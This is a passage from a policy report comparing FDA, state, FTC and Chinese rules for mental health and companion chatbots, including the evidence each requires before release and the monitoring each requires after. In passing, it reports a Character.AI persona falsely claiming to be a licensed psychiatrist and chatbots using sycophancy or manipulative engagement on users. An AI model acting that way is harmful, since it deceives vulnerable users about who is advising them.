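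In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress wrote them into law. UpDoc, the insulin app, has limited permission to make changes this way.

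For a therapy chatbot, a plan might allow a move to the next version of the same foundation model if the new version recognizes crises at least as well on a fixed set of tests and is no more likely to side with the user in a quarrel. Clinicians would then review its first thousand conversations, and the company would go back to the old version if unsafe replies had increased. These conditions are only as good as the tests, and nobody has shown that chatbots with better test scores help patients more.

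A plan is also of little use against changes the manufacturer doesn't control. The developer of the foundation model may alter it without notice, unless a contract lets the manufacturer keep a particular version. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the range of oversight the FDA is considering for changes to generative devices, from requiring the manufacturer only to document a change in its own quality records to requiring the agency's permission first.

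### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA has also begun to let a few companies collect data while offering unauthorized devices to patients. According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, the program is open to makers of digital devices for certain chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety. Patients must use the device as part of clinician-supervised outpatient care, and it must not present a potential for serious risk. The FDA plans to admit up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. These manufacturers can offer their devices only through ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model that rewards improvements in patients' health.

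The FDA may choose not to enforce the premarket authorization requirement for these manufacturers. It may also waive the rules on investigational devices, which normally govern research on unauthorized products, and the rules on informed consent and ethics boards. However, Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* reports that care providers must get enhanced consent from patients before using a TEMPO device.

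Manufacturers still have to give the FDA some evidence to take part. The agency looks for data showing that the device is adequately safe and works as designed, and it looks for a "reasonable expectation" that patients could benefit. It also suggests that applicants submit goals for patient outcomes, a statistical plan and a schedule for interim reports on adverse events and new risks, perhaps every six months. It expects participants to eventually use the data they collect to apply for marketing authorization.

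MedTech Dive reported in August 2026 that the FDA had admitted four companies:

| Company | Product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dexcom | Glucose Health Program | Diabetes and prediabetes |
| Cadence | A tool for managing blood pressure | Hypertension |
| Limbic | Unpacked, an AI voice agent | Depression and anxiety |
| SonderMind | Adjunctive Care Application, a phone app | Depression and anxiety |

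Limbic's product is the closest to an AI therapist. In Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, the company describes 20-minute phone sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy, which patients can join from a landline. A clinician is responsible for each patient, reviews the sessions, gets safety alerts in real time and can take over. Limbic says it sent the FDA more than 100 pages, including nine peer-reviewed studies. SonderMind's app is for adults aged 22 and over with moderate depression or anxiety who are also in therapy or taking medication, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. People who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who have post-traumatic stress disorder, are not supposed to use it.

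FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not evaluated the devices' effectiveness for the uses in the pilot. Taking part also doesn't indicate whether FDA will later authorize a device, according to the agency's slides. A company that advertised its place in TEMPO as approval would be misleading patients.

The pilot could still produce much better data than a consumer app does. Its patients have a recorded condition and a clinician, and Medicare's payment records could show whether they later needed emergency care. But the pilot doesn't require a comparison group. Medicare could create one by randomly assigning some clinics to start using a device six months after others. Without one, Limbic may find that its patients improved but be unable to tell how much of the improvement came from the voice agent, the clinician or the passage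 of time. The results will also come from supervised patients whom the company has screened, so they will be weak evidence about a chatbot that a suicidal teenager downloads alone.

Companies may have doubts about joining. Morgan Lewis (2025) criticized the FDA for giving few details about what participants gain. A therapy company would probably benefit most from the chance to be paid for treating Medicare patients before running the trial that authorization normally requires.

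### Less proof before release in return for monitoring

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, as quoted by Innolitics, asks whether the agency should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative device's benefits and risks and rely more on monitoring after release. TEMPO already does this, but only for a few products under supervision. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would repeat the tests its device passed before release, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for a decline in performance. The paper also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of this work.

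In November 2024, the FDA's outside advisers agreed that an application for a generative AI device should include a monitoring plan, especially when little is known about the foundation model, according to the FDA. Their suggestions included regular review of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, RAPS reports.

Innolitics argues for exchanging studies before release for monitoring afterward. A study before release tests one version of a product on one group of people, and the company has to pay for it before the product earns anything. Monitoring continues after the product changes and can detect failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells this kind of work to manufacturers and has itself proposed the exchange to the FDA, but the argument is sound for harms too rare for trials to detect. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, there would be about 20 cases among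 200,000 users. A company looking for them could notice a pattern, but only after those people had been harmed.

The argument is much weaker for effectiveness. A company can watch a million people use a chatbot without learning whether its therapy works, because it can't see how they would have done without it. If the FDA accepts uncertainty about the benefit at release, that uncertainty may never go away unless the monitoring includes a randomized comparison. The manufacturer would also have less reason to find out whether the product works once it was earning money, since a good result would change little and a bad one could end its sales. To withdraw the chatbot at that point, regulators would have to take it away from people who relied on it.

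A reasonable compromise would therefore require a controlled trial before release to test whether the therapy works, and rely on monitoring afterward to find rare harms and the effects of updates. For a low-risk product, the FDA could allow sales before the trial is done, with permission that expires on a fixed date unless the trial succeeds. Germany already sets a similar deadline for insurance payments for health apps.

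Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through on monitoring devices after release. Existing guidance lets the agency authorize some devices while questions about effectiveness remain and have manufacturers answer them with later data, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. She also points out that current quality rules require new testing after a design change, whereas a generative device's performance may drift without one. The FDA might need new legal powers to require continuous checks.

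People also disagree about who should do the monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's paper makes manufacturers responsible, with a possible role for clinicians, health institutions and insurers. MedTech Dive also summarizes the more than 100 comments the agency received when it asked how to monitor AI devices in use. Hospitals wanted manufacturers to do the monitoring because some rural hospitals lack the staff. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed new duties for every product and argued that existing quality rules were enough. Another trade group suggested that models that don't change by themselves might need no special monitoring. That may be right for a program that reads X-rays, but a therapy chatbot with a fixed model can still drift over a long conversation, as Grow Therapy's did.

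Patients asked for data that manufacturers seldom collect. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, listed extra appointments, delays in care, confusion about the AI's role and emotional distress. Several of these would work well for monitoring therapy chatbots, because users can report a canceled appointment more reliably than a change in their own judgment.

The FDA plans to issue guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices during the current fiscal year, but it does not review the chatbots that most people use for support. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of companions and chatbots, including those not marketed for health. Until another law requires it, the makers of these chatbots can decide whether to monitor users' mental health and whether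 to publish what they find.

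## What chatbot laws require, compared with device rules

The FDA can demand evidence only for products that count as medical devices. Since 2025, US states have passed laws that apply directly to chatbots, including many chatbots that the FDA never reviews. Some states ban AI therapy, while others only prohibit chatbots from posing as therapists. Utah permits mental health chatbots on certain conditions, and a growing number of states regulate companion chatbots. None of the laws described here requires a company to show that its chatbot helps people before offering it to the public.

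### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois passed the best-known ban on AI therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in August 2025. It prohibits anyone from providing or advertising therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling and notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations or detect clients' emotions. The penalty is up to \$10,000 per violation.

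The Illinois act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and "improve" could cover many coaching chatbots. But the act exempts publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer" therapy. A company might therefore try to qualify for the exemption by no longer describing its chatbot as therapy, although it is unclear whether an interactive chatbot counts as self-help material. If it does, a product's status in Illinois depends on its maker's claims, much as under federal law.

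Nevada's ban also covers a product's design. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it. This seems to cover a chatbot whose hidden instructions tell it to conduct therapy, even if its advertising never mentions therapy. It probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not program specifically for therapy. The bill also bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide such care. Each violation can cost up to \$15,000.

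*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) adds Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont to the list. Rhode Island's law resembles Illinois's and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bans differ most in how they treat software that federal regulators have reviewed.

| State | What the law bans | Exception for federally reviewed software |
|---|---|---|
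| Illinois | Therapy that no licensed professional conducts | None |
| Nevada | AI programmed to give professional mental health care, and claims that AI can give it | None |
| Maine | AI therapy that no licensed professional provides | Yes, if federal health authorities have authorized it |
| Vermont | Mental health services that no mental health professional provides | Yes, if the FDA has authorized it and a professional prescribes or recommends it |
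| Colorado | Claims that AI provides psychotherapy, and therapists' use of AI to talk with clients unless they take part in real time | Only if it doesn't diagnose or treat a disorder |

Vermont's exception is the clearest. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lets professionals use FDA-authorized digital therapeutics and allows chatbots in approved research. So a company can run a trial, take the results to the FDA and then sell its product through clinicians in Vermont. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on April 13, has a similar exception. According to the law firm Orrick, it covers approved research and tools authorized by the US health department, which includes the FDA, or by the agency that runs Medicare. But in Illinois, a psychologist probably couldn't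 let clients talk to a therapy chatbot even if the FDA had authorized it.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), a company may not state or imply, in advertising or in the chatbot's replies, that its AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist. The law does not ban the conversation itself, although Becker's describes it as a ban on therapy chatbots.

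Colorado's exemptions would give therapists more freedom to use a coaching app with no trial evidence than an FDA-authorized depression chatbot backed by trials. The law exempts coaching, journaling, breathing exercises and other wellness tools if they don't treat a disorder and carry a clear notice that they don't replace clinical care. It also exempts software that the FDA has authorized or placed under enforcement discretion, but on the same two conditions. The depression chatbot would not qualify, because it treats a disorder. Therapists could hardly use Limbic's voice agent for depression either, because a therapist must take part in the session as it happens and may not simply review it later.

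California also nearly enacted a ban. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, describes a bill that would have stopped AI from providing or advertising therapy. It passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

### Bans on posing as a therapist

Tennessee and Idaho took a narrower approach in April 2026, prohibiting chatbots from presenting themselves as qualified mental health professionals, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots*. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* reports that Nebraska's law, effective July 2027, bars conversational AI from claiming it is designed to provide professional mental health care.

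A state may not need a new law to stop chatbots from posing as mental health professionals. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 under its existing medical licensing law. *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that an investigator posing as a patient found a character called "Emilie" that claimed to be a psychiatrist, gave an invalid license number and offered to assess whether medication might help. In August 2025, Texas opened an investigation of Character.AI and Meta under consumer protection law, over claims that they marketed chatbots as mental health tools.

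These cases are easy to prove because a transcript shows what the chatbot claimed to be. But they address only false beliefs about the chatbot's credentials. A chatbot that says it is an unlicensed AI can still give the same advice as "Emilie", whether or not that advice works.

### Utah's conditions

Utah allows mental health chatbots to operate. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) covers generative chatbots that hold therapy-like conversations if the maker says they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if "a reasonable person would believe" they can. The law can therefore cover a chatbot even if its maker makes no claims about therapy. It excludes tools that provide only scripted content, such as guided meditations.

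The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a gap of more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. Its maker may not sell users' messages, share them except in limited cases, or use them to choose advertisements. Fines run up to \$2,500 per violation.

In Utah, a chatbot maker can also gain a defense against state accusations of practicing without a license by writing a detailed safety policy, filing it with the state and following it. The policy has to involve licensed therapists in development, give users a way to report harmful conversations, and provide for regular reviews of "safety, accuracy, and efficacy". The maker must also keep records of the foundation models and training data it used.

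One condition is that the maker must test the chatbot before release, and regularly afterwards, to ensure that its output is no riskier than therapy with a licensed therapist. This is much harder than it looks. Suppose 1 percent of people in therapy suffer serious harm over a few months. A trial would need about 6,200 people in each group to show convincingly that the chatbot's rate is no more than half a percentage point higher, even if the true rates were equal. Kai's trial had 336 people in its chatbot group.

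A company would probably have clinicians compare transcripts. That is a reasonable way to find dangerous replies, but it can't establish how often users are harmed. The statute doesn't specify a method or require the state to approve the policy, so a court might be the first to examine the testing closely. The company can also skip the procedure if it forgoes the defense.

### Companion chatbot laws

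Companion laws apply to chatbots that form an ongoing relationship with the user, whether or not anyone calls the conversation therapy. New York's took effect on November 5, 2025. Operators must detect signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, direct the user to crisis services, and remind the user that they are talking to a machine. The attorney general can seek \$15,000 a day from companies that don't comply.

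MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, all of which require a crisis protocol. New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island require reminders every three hours for all users, while California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon require them only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. The protocols in Georgia and Washington also cover self-harm related to eating disorders, and those in Connecticut and Rhode Island cover threats to other people.

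There is little reason to think that these reminders would stop a chatbot from changing a user's beliefs. People in the conspiracy experiments changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI. A reminder might still help a user who has started to think of the chatbot as a person, or prompt a tired teenager to go to bed.

Washington's law comes closer to regulating influence itself. From January 1, 2027, it will restrict "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as building a romantic bond or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Users will be able to sue, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A regulator or parent could look for these techniques in a transcript, which should be easier than proving the significant harm that the EU's manipulation ban requires. Adults don't get this protection, even though adults in the three-week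 sycophancy experiment became less satisfied with other people.

It is often unclear which chatbots these laws cover. California's law covers any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Many therapy and coaching chatbots would meet this definition, and the law has no exemption for health software. CalMatters (2025) says the law covers ChatGPT too. But MultiState finds that most companion laws exempt systems whose primary purpose isn't companionship. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot could therefore argue that it must provide a crisis protocol in one state but not in another.

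### California's annual report

California adds a public report to the usual reminders and crisis protocols. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), operators must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year, beginning on July 1, 2027. The report has three parts:

1. The number of times the operator sent a user a crisis referral in the previous calendar year.
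2. The operator's protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation.
3. Its protocols for preventing the chatbot from responding about suicidal ideation or actions with the user.

The law took effect at the start of 2026, so the first reports should cover its first year. The office will post data from them online. The reports may contain only these items and no personal information. This protects users, but it leaves out how many people used the chatbot, how many were in crisis and what happened to them afterwards.

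Without those figures, the number of referrals means little. Suppose 1,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts. The first chatbot recognizes 900 and refers each one once, so its operator reports 900 referrals. The second recognizes only 300 but refers each one five times, so its operator reports 1,500. The second looks more active although it missed 700 people. Such differences are realistic because the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested ranged from stopping after one refusal to continuing through nearly ten.

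An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It would also have required regular audits by an independent third party. With counts of both detections and referrals, the office could at least have estimated how often a recognized crisis led to a referral. The legislature removed these requirements before it passed the law.

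Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", the only demand for evidence in the law. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that the law does not specify which methods are suitable. A questionnaire validated on patients may not work when software infers the answers from casual messages. The requirement covers only how operators measure suicidal ideation, so they need no evidence that their response to a crisis helps.

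Enforcement depends mostly on users. The law sets no civil penalty, but anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or \$1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user who never saw a required crisis referral might be able to sue. A missing annual report doesn't directly injure any user, so it is harder to see who could sue over it, although the state might try to do so under its general law against unlawful business practices.

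Child safety advocates had wanted a stronger law. In WIND's *California governor vetoes bill to restrict kids' access to AI chatbots*, an advocate named Steyer calls the law "basically a Nothing Burger", while an OpenAI spokesperson praises its "clear guardrails". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the same week. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that he worried its broad restrictions could amount to a total ban for minors.

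### Does any chatbot law require proof of benefit?

Of the state laws above, only Utah's and Nevada's mention efficacy. Utah's reviews are part of an optional defense. Nevada's education department must find a way to examine the "accuracy and efficacy" of AI that school staff use while providing mental health services to pupils. Neither law specifies an outcome, a comparison group or a minimum effect.

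A bill in the Maine Legislature would have gone much further, letting minors use therapy chatbots only if certain requirements were met, including a professional's prescription and "robust, independent, peer-reviewed clinical trial data" showing safety and efficacy for specific conditions and populations. The bill died when the legislature adjourned in April 2026, according to LegiScan's *ME LD2162* (2026). None of the larger chatbot trials would have met its standard, since they tested adults and often involved the chatbots' makers.

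States may have avoided requiring proof of benefit because they were adapting licensing laws. A human therapist gets a license by completing training and passing exams, and never has to show that clients improve. There is more reason to require trials of a chatbot, because the trials behind therapists' methods tested human therapists, and a chatbot can reach a million people before anyone knows whether it delivers those methods well.

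Vermont and Maine avoid the problem by relying on federal reviewers, which seems sensible for small states that couldn't afford to evaluate trials themselves. Their exceptions currently cover only older types of programs, because the FDA hasn't authorized any generative AI device for a mental health condition.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the closest thing to a general rule about proof. Federal law bans deceptive advertising, and the FTC treats an objective health claim as deceptive if the company lacked adequate evidence when it made it. Under its 2022 guidance, the agency expects randomized controlled trials in people for most health benefit claims. The rule applies to wellness apps as well as medical devices.

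The FTC has already applied this principle to software. In 2016, the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, agreed to pay \$2 million after the agency alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for its claims that the games improved performance at work and protected against memory loss. In 2025, the FTC finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's. A company that claimed its chatbot was as good as a therapist would be in a similar position.

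However, the FTC can act only when a company makes a claim. A company needs evidence to say its chatbot "reduces anxiety by 30 percent," but not to call it "a friend who's always there," which is too vague to test. The agency also usually acts after people have bought the product, and it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim unless the company has broken a specific rule or order. FTC enforcement therefore discourages false promises, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether an unadvertised benefit is real.

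In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to describe how they check whether their chatbots affect children and how they use the conversations they store. Lopopolo names Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI among them. The orders don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. They could still be valuable, because companies hold test results and usage records that outside researchers can't get. An agency report comparing those tests would give state lawmakers better evidence than company statements.

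### Federal bills and preemption

Congress has considered several bills, most of them about children. In spring 2026, a House committee approved the KIDS Act package, which includes the SAFE Bots Act. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the bill would create a federal standard with disclosures, breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use and mental health safeguards. A Senate bill, S. 4199, contains findings that companies keep users engaged with features such as frequent notifications and typing indicators, at the risk of emotional dependency in minors. None of these provisions would require a company to show that its chatbot improves anyone's mental health.

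President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The draft was supposed to leave child safety laws alone, which suggests that bans on AI therapy for adults are more at risk than rules on companion chatbots for minors. *Paranoid Android*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG, notes that an executive order is an instruction to federal agencies and lacks the force of a regulation. A state law therefore remains in effect unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

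A federal law on medical devices could matter sooner, because it already bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The Supreme Court has applied this to devices with premarket approval, but held in 1996 that it mostly doesn't protect devices cleared through 510(k). If the FDA authorized a therapy chatbot with special controls for that type of device, the maker could argue that Illinois may not ban it. Illinois could reply that it is regulating who may practice therapy, which states have always done. The outcome would probably depend on how specific the FDA's controls were.

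Clinician groups wanted uniform national protections, including clear definitions of "therapy" and of a mental health device, according to AGG's review of the 116 comments the FDA received on its 2025 advisory meeting. Some developers also wanted the FDA to separate wellness tools from those that make clinical claims. But a national standard would help users only if it were at least as demanding as the state laws it replaced.

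### China's rules on human-like AI

China has proposed broader duties for chatbots. In December 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with the public. Under the draft, companies may not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. Companies must also watch for signs of extreme emotion or addiction and intervene. If a user explicitly threatens suicide, a person must take over the conversation and alert the user's guardian or emergency contact.

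Companies would also have to assess safety when they launch such a service, make major changes, or reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They would send the assessment to a provincial office of the regulator. Officials would then have information before and during use that no American state gets. The duty to reassess after a major change suits software that companies update often. The assessment would cover safety and compliance, but not benefits, such as whether a therapy chatbot relieves depression.

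China's draft rules also carry risks. To find dependent users, a company has to analyze every user's emotions, including those of the great majority who are not at risk. This analysis could alert a human to someone in danger, but it could also expose or misread very private feelings. The regulator that receives the company's assessments also polices online speech. Illinois, by contrast, forbids therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions.

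### The requirements side by side

The table compares what US regulators generally require of a company. It leaves out lawsuits over individual harms, which are possible for all five kinds of product.

| Product | Proof before release | Duty to report harm | Monitoring | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared digital therapeutic | Clinical data on the product itself, in recent cases from a sham-controlled trial | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, to the FDA | Must evaluate complaints; the FDA can order a study | Recall, seizure or a court order |
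| TEMPO device | Data on safety, and a reasonable expectation of benefit | Regular reports to the FDA on adverse events, as set out in the company's plan | Clinician supervision and data on patient outcomes | The FDA can end its leniency and enforce the usual rules |
| Wellness app | None, but needs evidence for any health claims it advertises | None to the FDA | None under device rules | FTC or state action over deceptive claims; fines where a state treats it as therapy |
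| Companion chatbot | None of benefit; many states require a crisis protocol | None for individual cases; California wants a yearly count of referrals | Detection of suicidal thoughts | \$15,000 a day in New York; private suits in California, Oregon and Washington |
| General-purpose chatbot | None for emotional support | None to a health regulator | Detection of suicidal thoughts where a companion law applies | As for companions where those laws apply, plus action over deceptive claims |

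A cleared digital therapeutic is the only product here whose maker must show an effect on patients before selling it. The maker of a companion chatbot may have a stricter duty to respond to a crisis than the maker of a wellness app, but has no stricter duty to report what happened. General-purpose chatbots are the most widely used of these products, yet their makers have the fewest duties concerning mental health.

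One product can appear in several rows. A therapy chatbot with FDA clearance and a long memory might also count as a companion chatbot under California law. Its maker would then report a suicide attempt to the FDA and the number of crisis referrals to the state, and neither agency would have all the information.

### Who falls between the regimes

Coaching chatbots are the easiest to overlook. Suppose an employer gives its staff a chatbot that coaches them to be more assertive. The FDA doesn't review it because it treats no disorder, and it doesn't claim to be a therapist. It might also fall outside California's companion law, which excludes bots that a company uses only for "a business' operational purposes". The chatbot could change how hundreds of employees see their managers without any regulator asking for evidence, unless the maker advertised a benefit that the FTC could check.

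People with a disorder who use a product sold for another purpose are also poorly protected. For example, someone with anorexia can ask an AI fitness coach for a calorie target. Washington's crisis protocol for eating disorders might help if the coach counts as a companion chatbot, but one that only sets targets and tracks weight probably doesn't. The maker may not know that the user is ill and has no duty to find out.

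Makers of specialist therapy apps complain of a different gap. Newsday reports that people in Illinois who download Ash, an AI therapy app, see a message saying that "misguided legislation" has banned apps like it while leaving general chatbots unregulated. Ash's maker has an obvious interest in this argument, but the wording of the bans partly supports it, because a company that hires clinicians and builds a therapy program is easier to prosecute than one whose general-purpose chatbot gives similar advice when asked.

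The trials leave it unclear how much users lose when such an app closes. In Kuta and colleagues' small trial, depression scores improved about as much with ChatGPT as with a specialist chatbot. People who switch to ChatGPT may therefore do no worse on average, but they may lose safety features such as an alert to their therapist. A specialist company can provide such features more easily because it knows why people use its product.

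### The case for lighter rules

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state's ban could "prematurely deny" people a safe and effective treatment. Companies still have to show that the treatment is effective, but the objection to a permanent ban doesn't depend on their having done so. Even if a company showed this in an excellent trial, it couldn't offer the chatbot as therapy in Nevada or Illinois without a change in the law.

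Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois agency that enforces its ban, told Newsday that therapy needs empathy, clinical judgment and ethical responsibility, "none of which AI can truly replicate right now". The words "right now" weaken the case for a ban without an exception, because if the problem is what AI can currently do, better evidence should eventually change the rule. A ban makes more sense if the problem is that only a human can take responsibility, since evidence about AI's abilities would then be irrelevant. Vermont offers a compromise by letting a company present new evidence to the FDA while a professional remains responsible for recommending the product.

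Supporters and opponents of a ban both cite the shortage of therapists. Padilla's office says that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, and that more people are turning to chatbots as a result. Supporters argue that these people need protection because no clinician is watching over them, while opponents argue that a ban would leave them with no help at all. Which side is right depends on what these people would do after a ban.

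Broad rules can also take away useful products that have little to do with therapy. Technology companies argued that California's stricter 2025 bill could have deprived children of AI tutors and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia. That is a fair objection to a rule covering every human-like chatbot, but a weaker one to requiring evidence from companies that deliberately try to change how a child thinks or feels, because a dyslexia test isn't meant to do that.

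Disclosure rules such as Utah's are the cheapest alternative and leave adults free to choose. They work best for facts users can act on, such as whether the company sells their messages. They work less well for effectiveness, because a company can't disclose a result it has never measured. Utah could require makers to state whether the chatbot has been tested in a controlled trial, and with what result. Users could then choose better, and a company with good evidence would gain an advantage over competitors without it.

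### Effects of the laws so far

No published study yet appears to have examined whether these laws have reduced harm, changed how people use chatbots or led more people to see therapists. Most of the laws are less than a year old, and several have not taken effect. Reports that an app has left a state show that a ban changed a company's behavior, but not how the app's former users fared.

Because the laws start on different dates, researchers could run a reasonable test of their effects by comparing states. Suppose the share of Illinois adults using a therapy app fell from 5 to 2 percent after the ban, while in similar states without a ban it fell from 5 to 4 percent. The ban's estimated effect would be the extra fall of 2 percentage points. Suppose also that the share using general-purpose chatbots for emotional support rose from 16 to 20 percent in Illinois and from 16 to 18 percent elsewhere.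 The ban's estimated effect on that use would be a rise of 2 points, and most of the people who gave up therapy apps would probably have moved to products subject to fewer legal duties.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that 2-point rise, researchers would have to survey about 11,000 people in Illinois and as many elsewhere, both before and after the ban. They would also need surveys from before August 2025 that asked the relevant questions. Effects on suicide attempts would be even harder to detect, because attempts are rare and many other things affect them. California's reports won't provide the missing evidence, because they begin with the law's first year and include no earlier figures for comparison.
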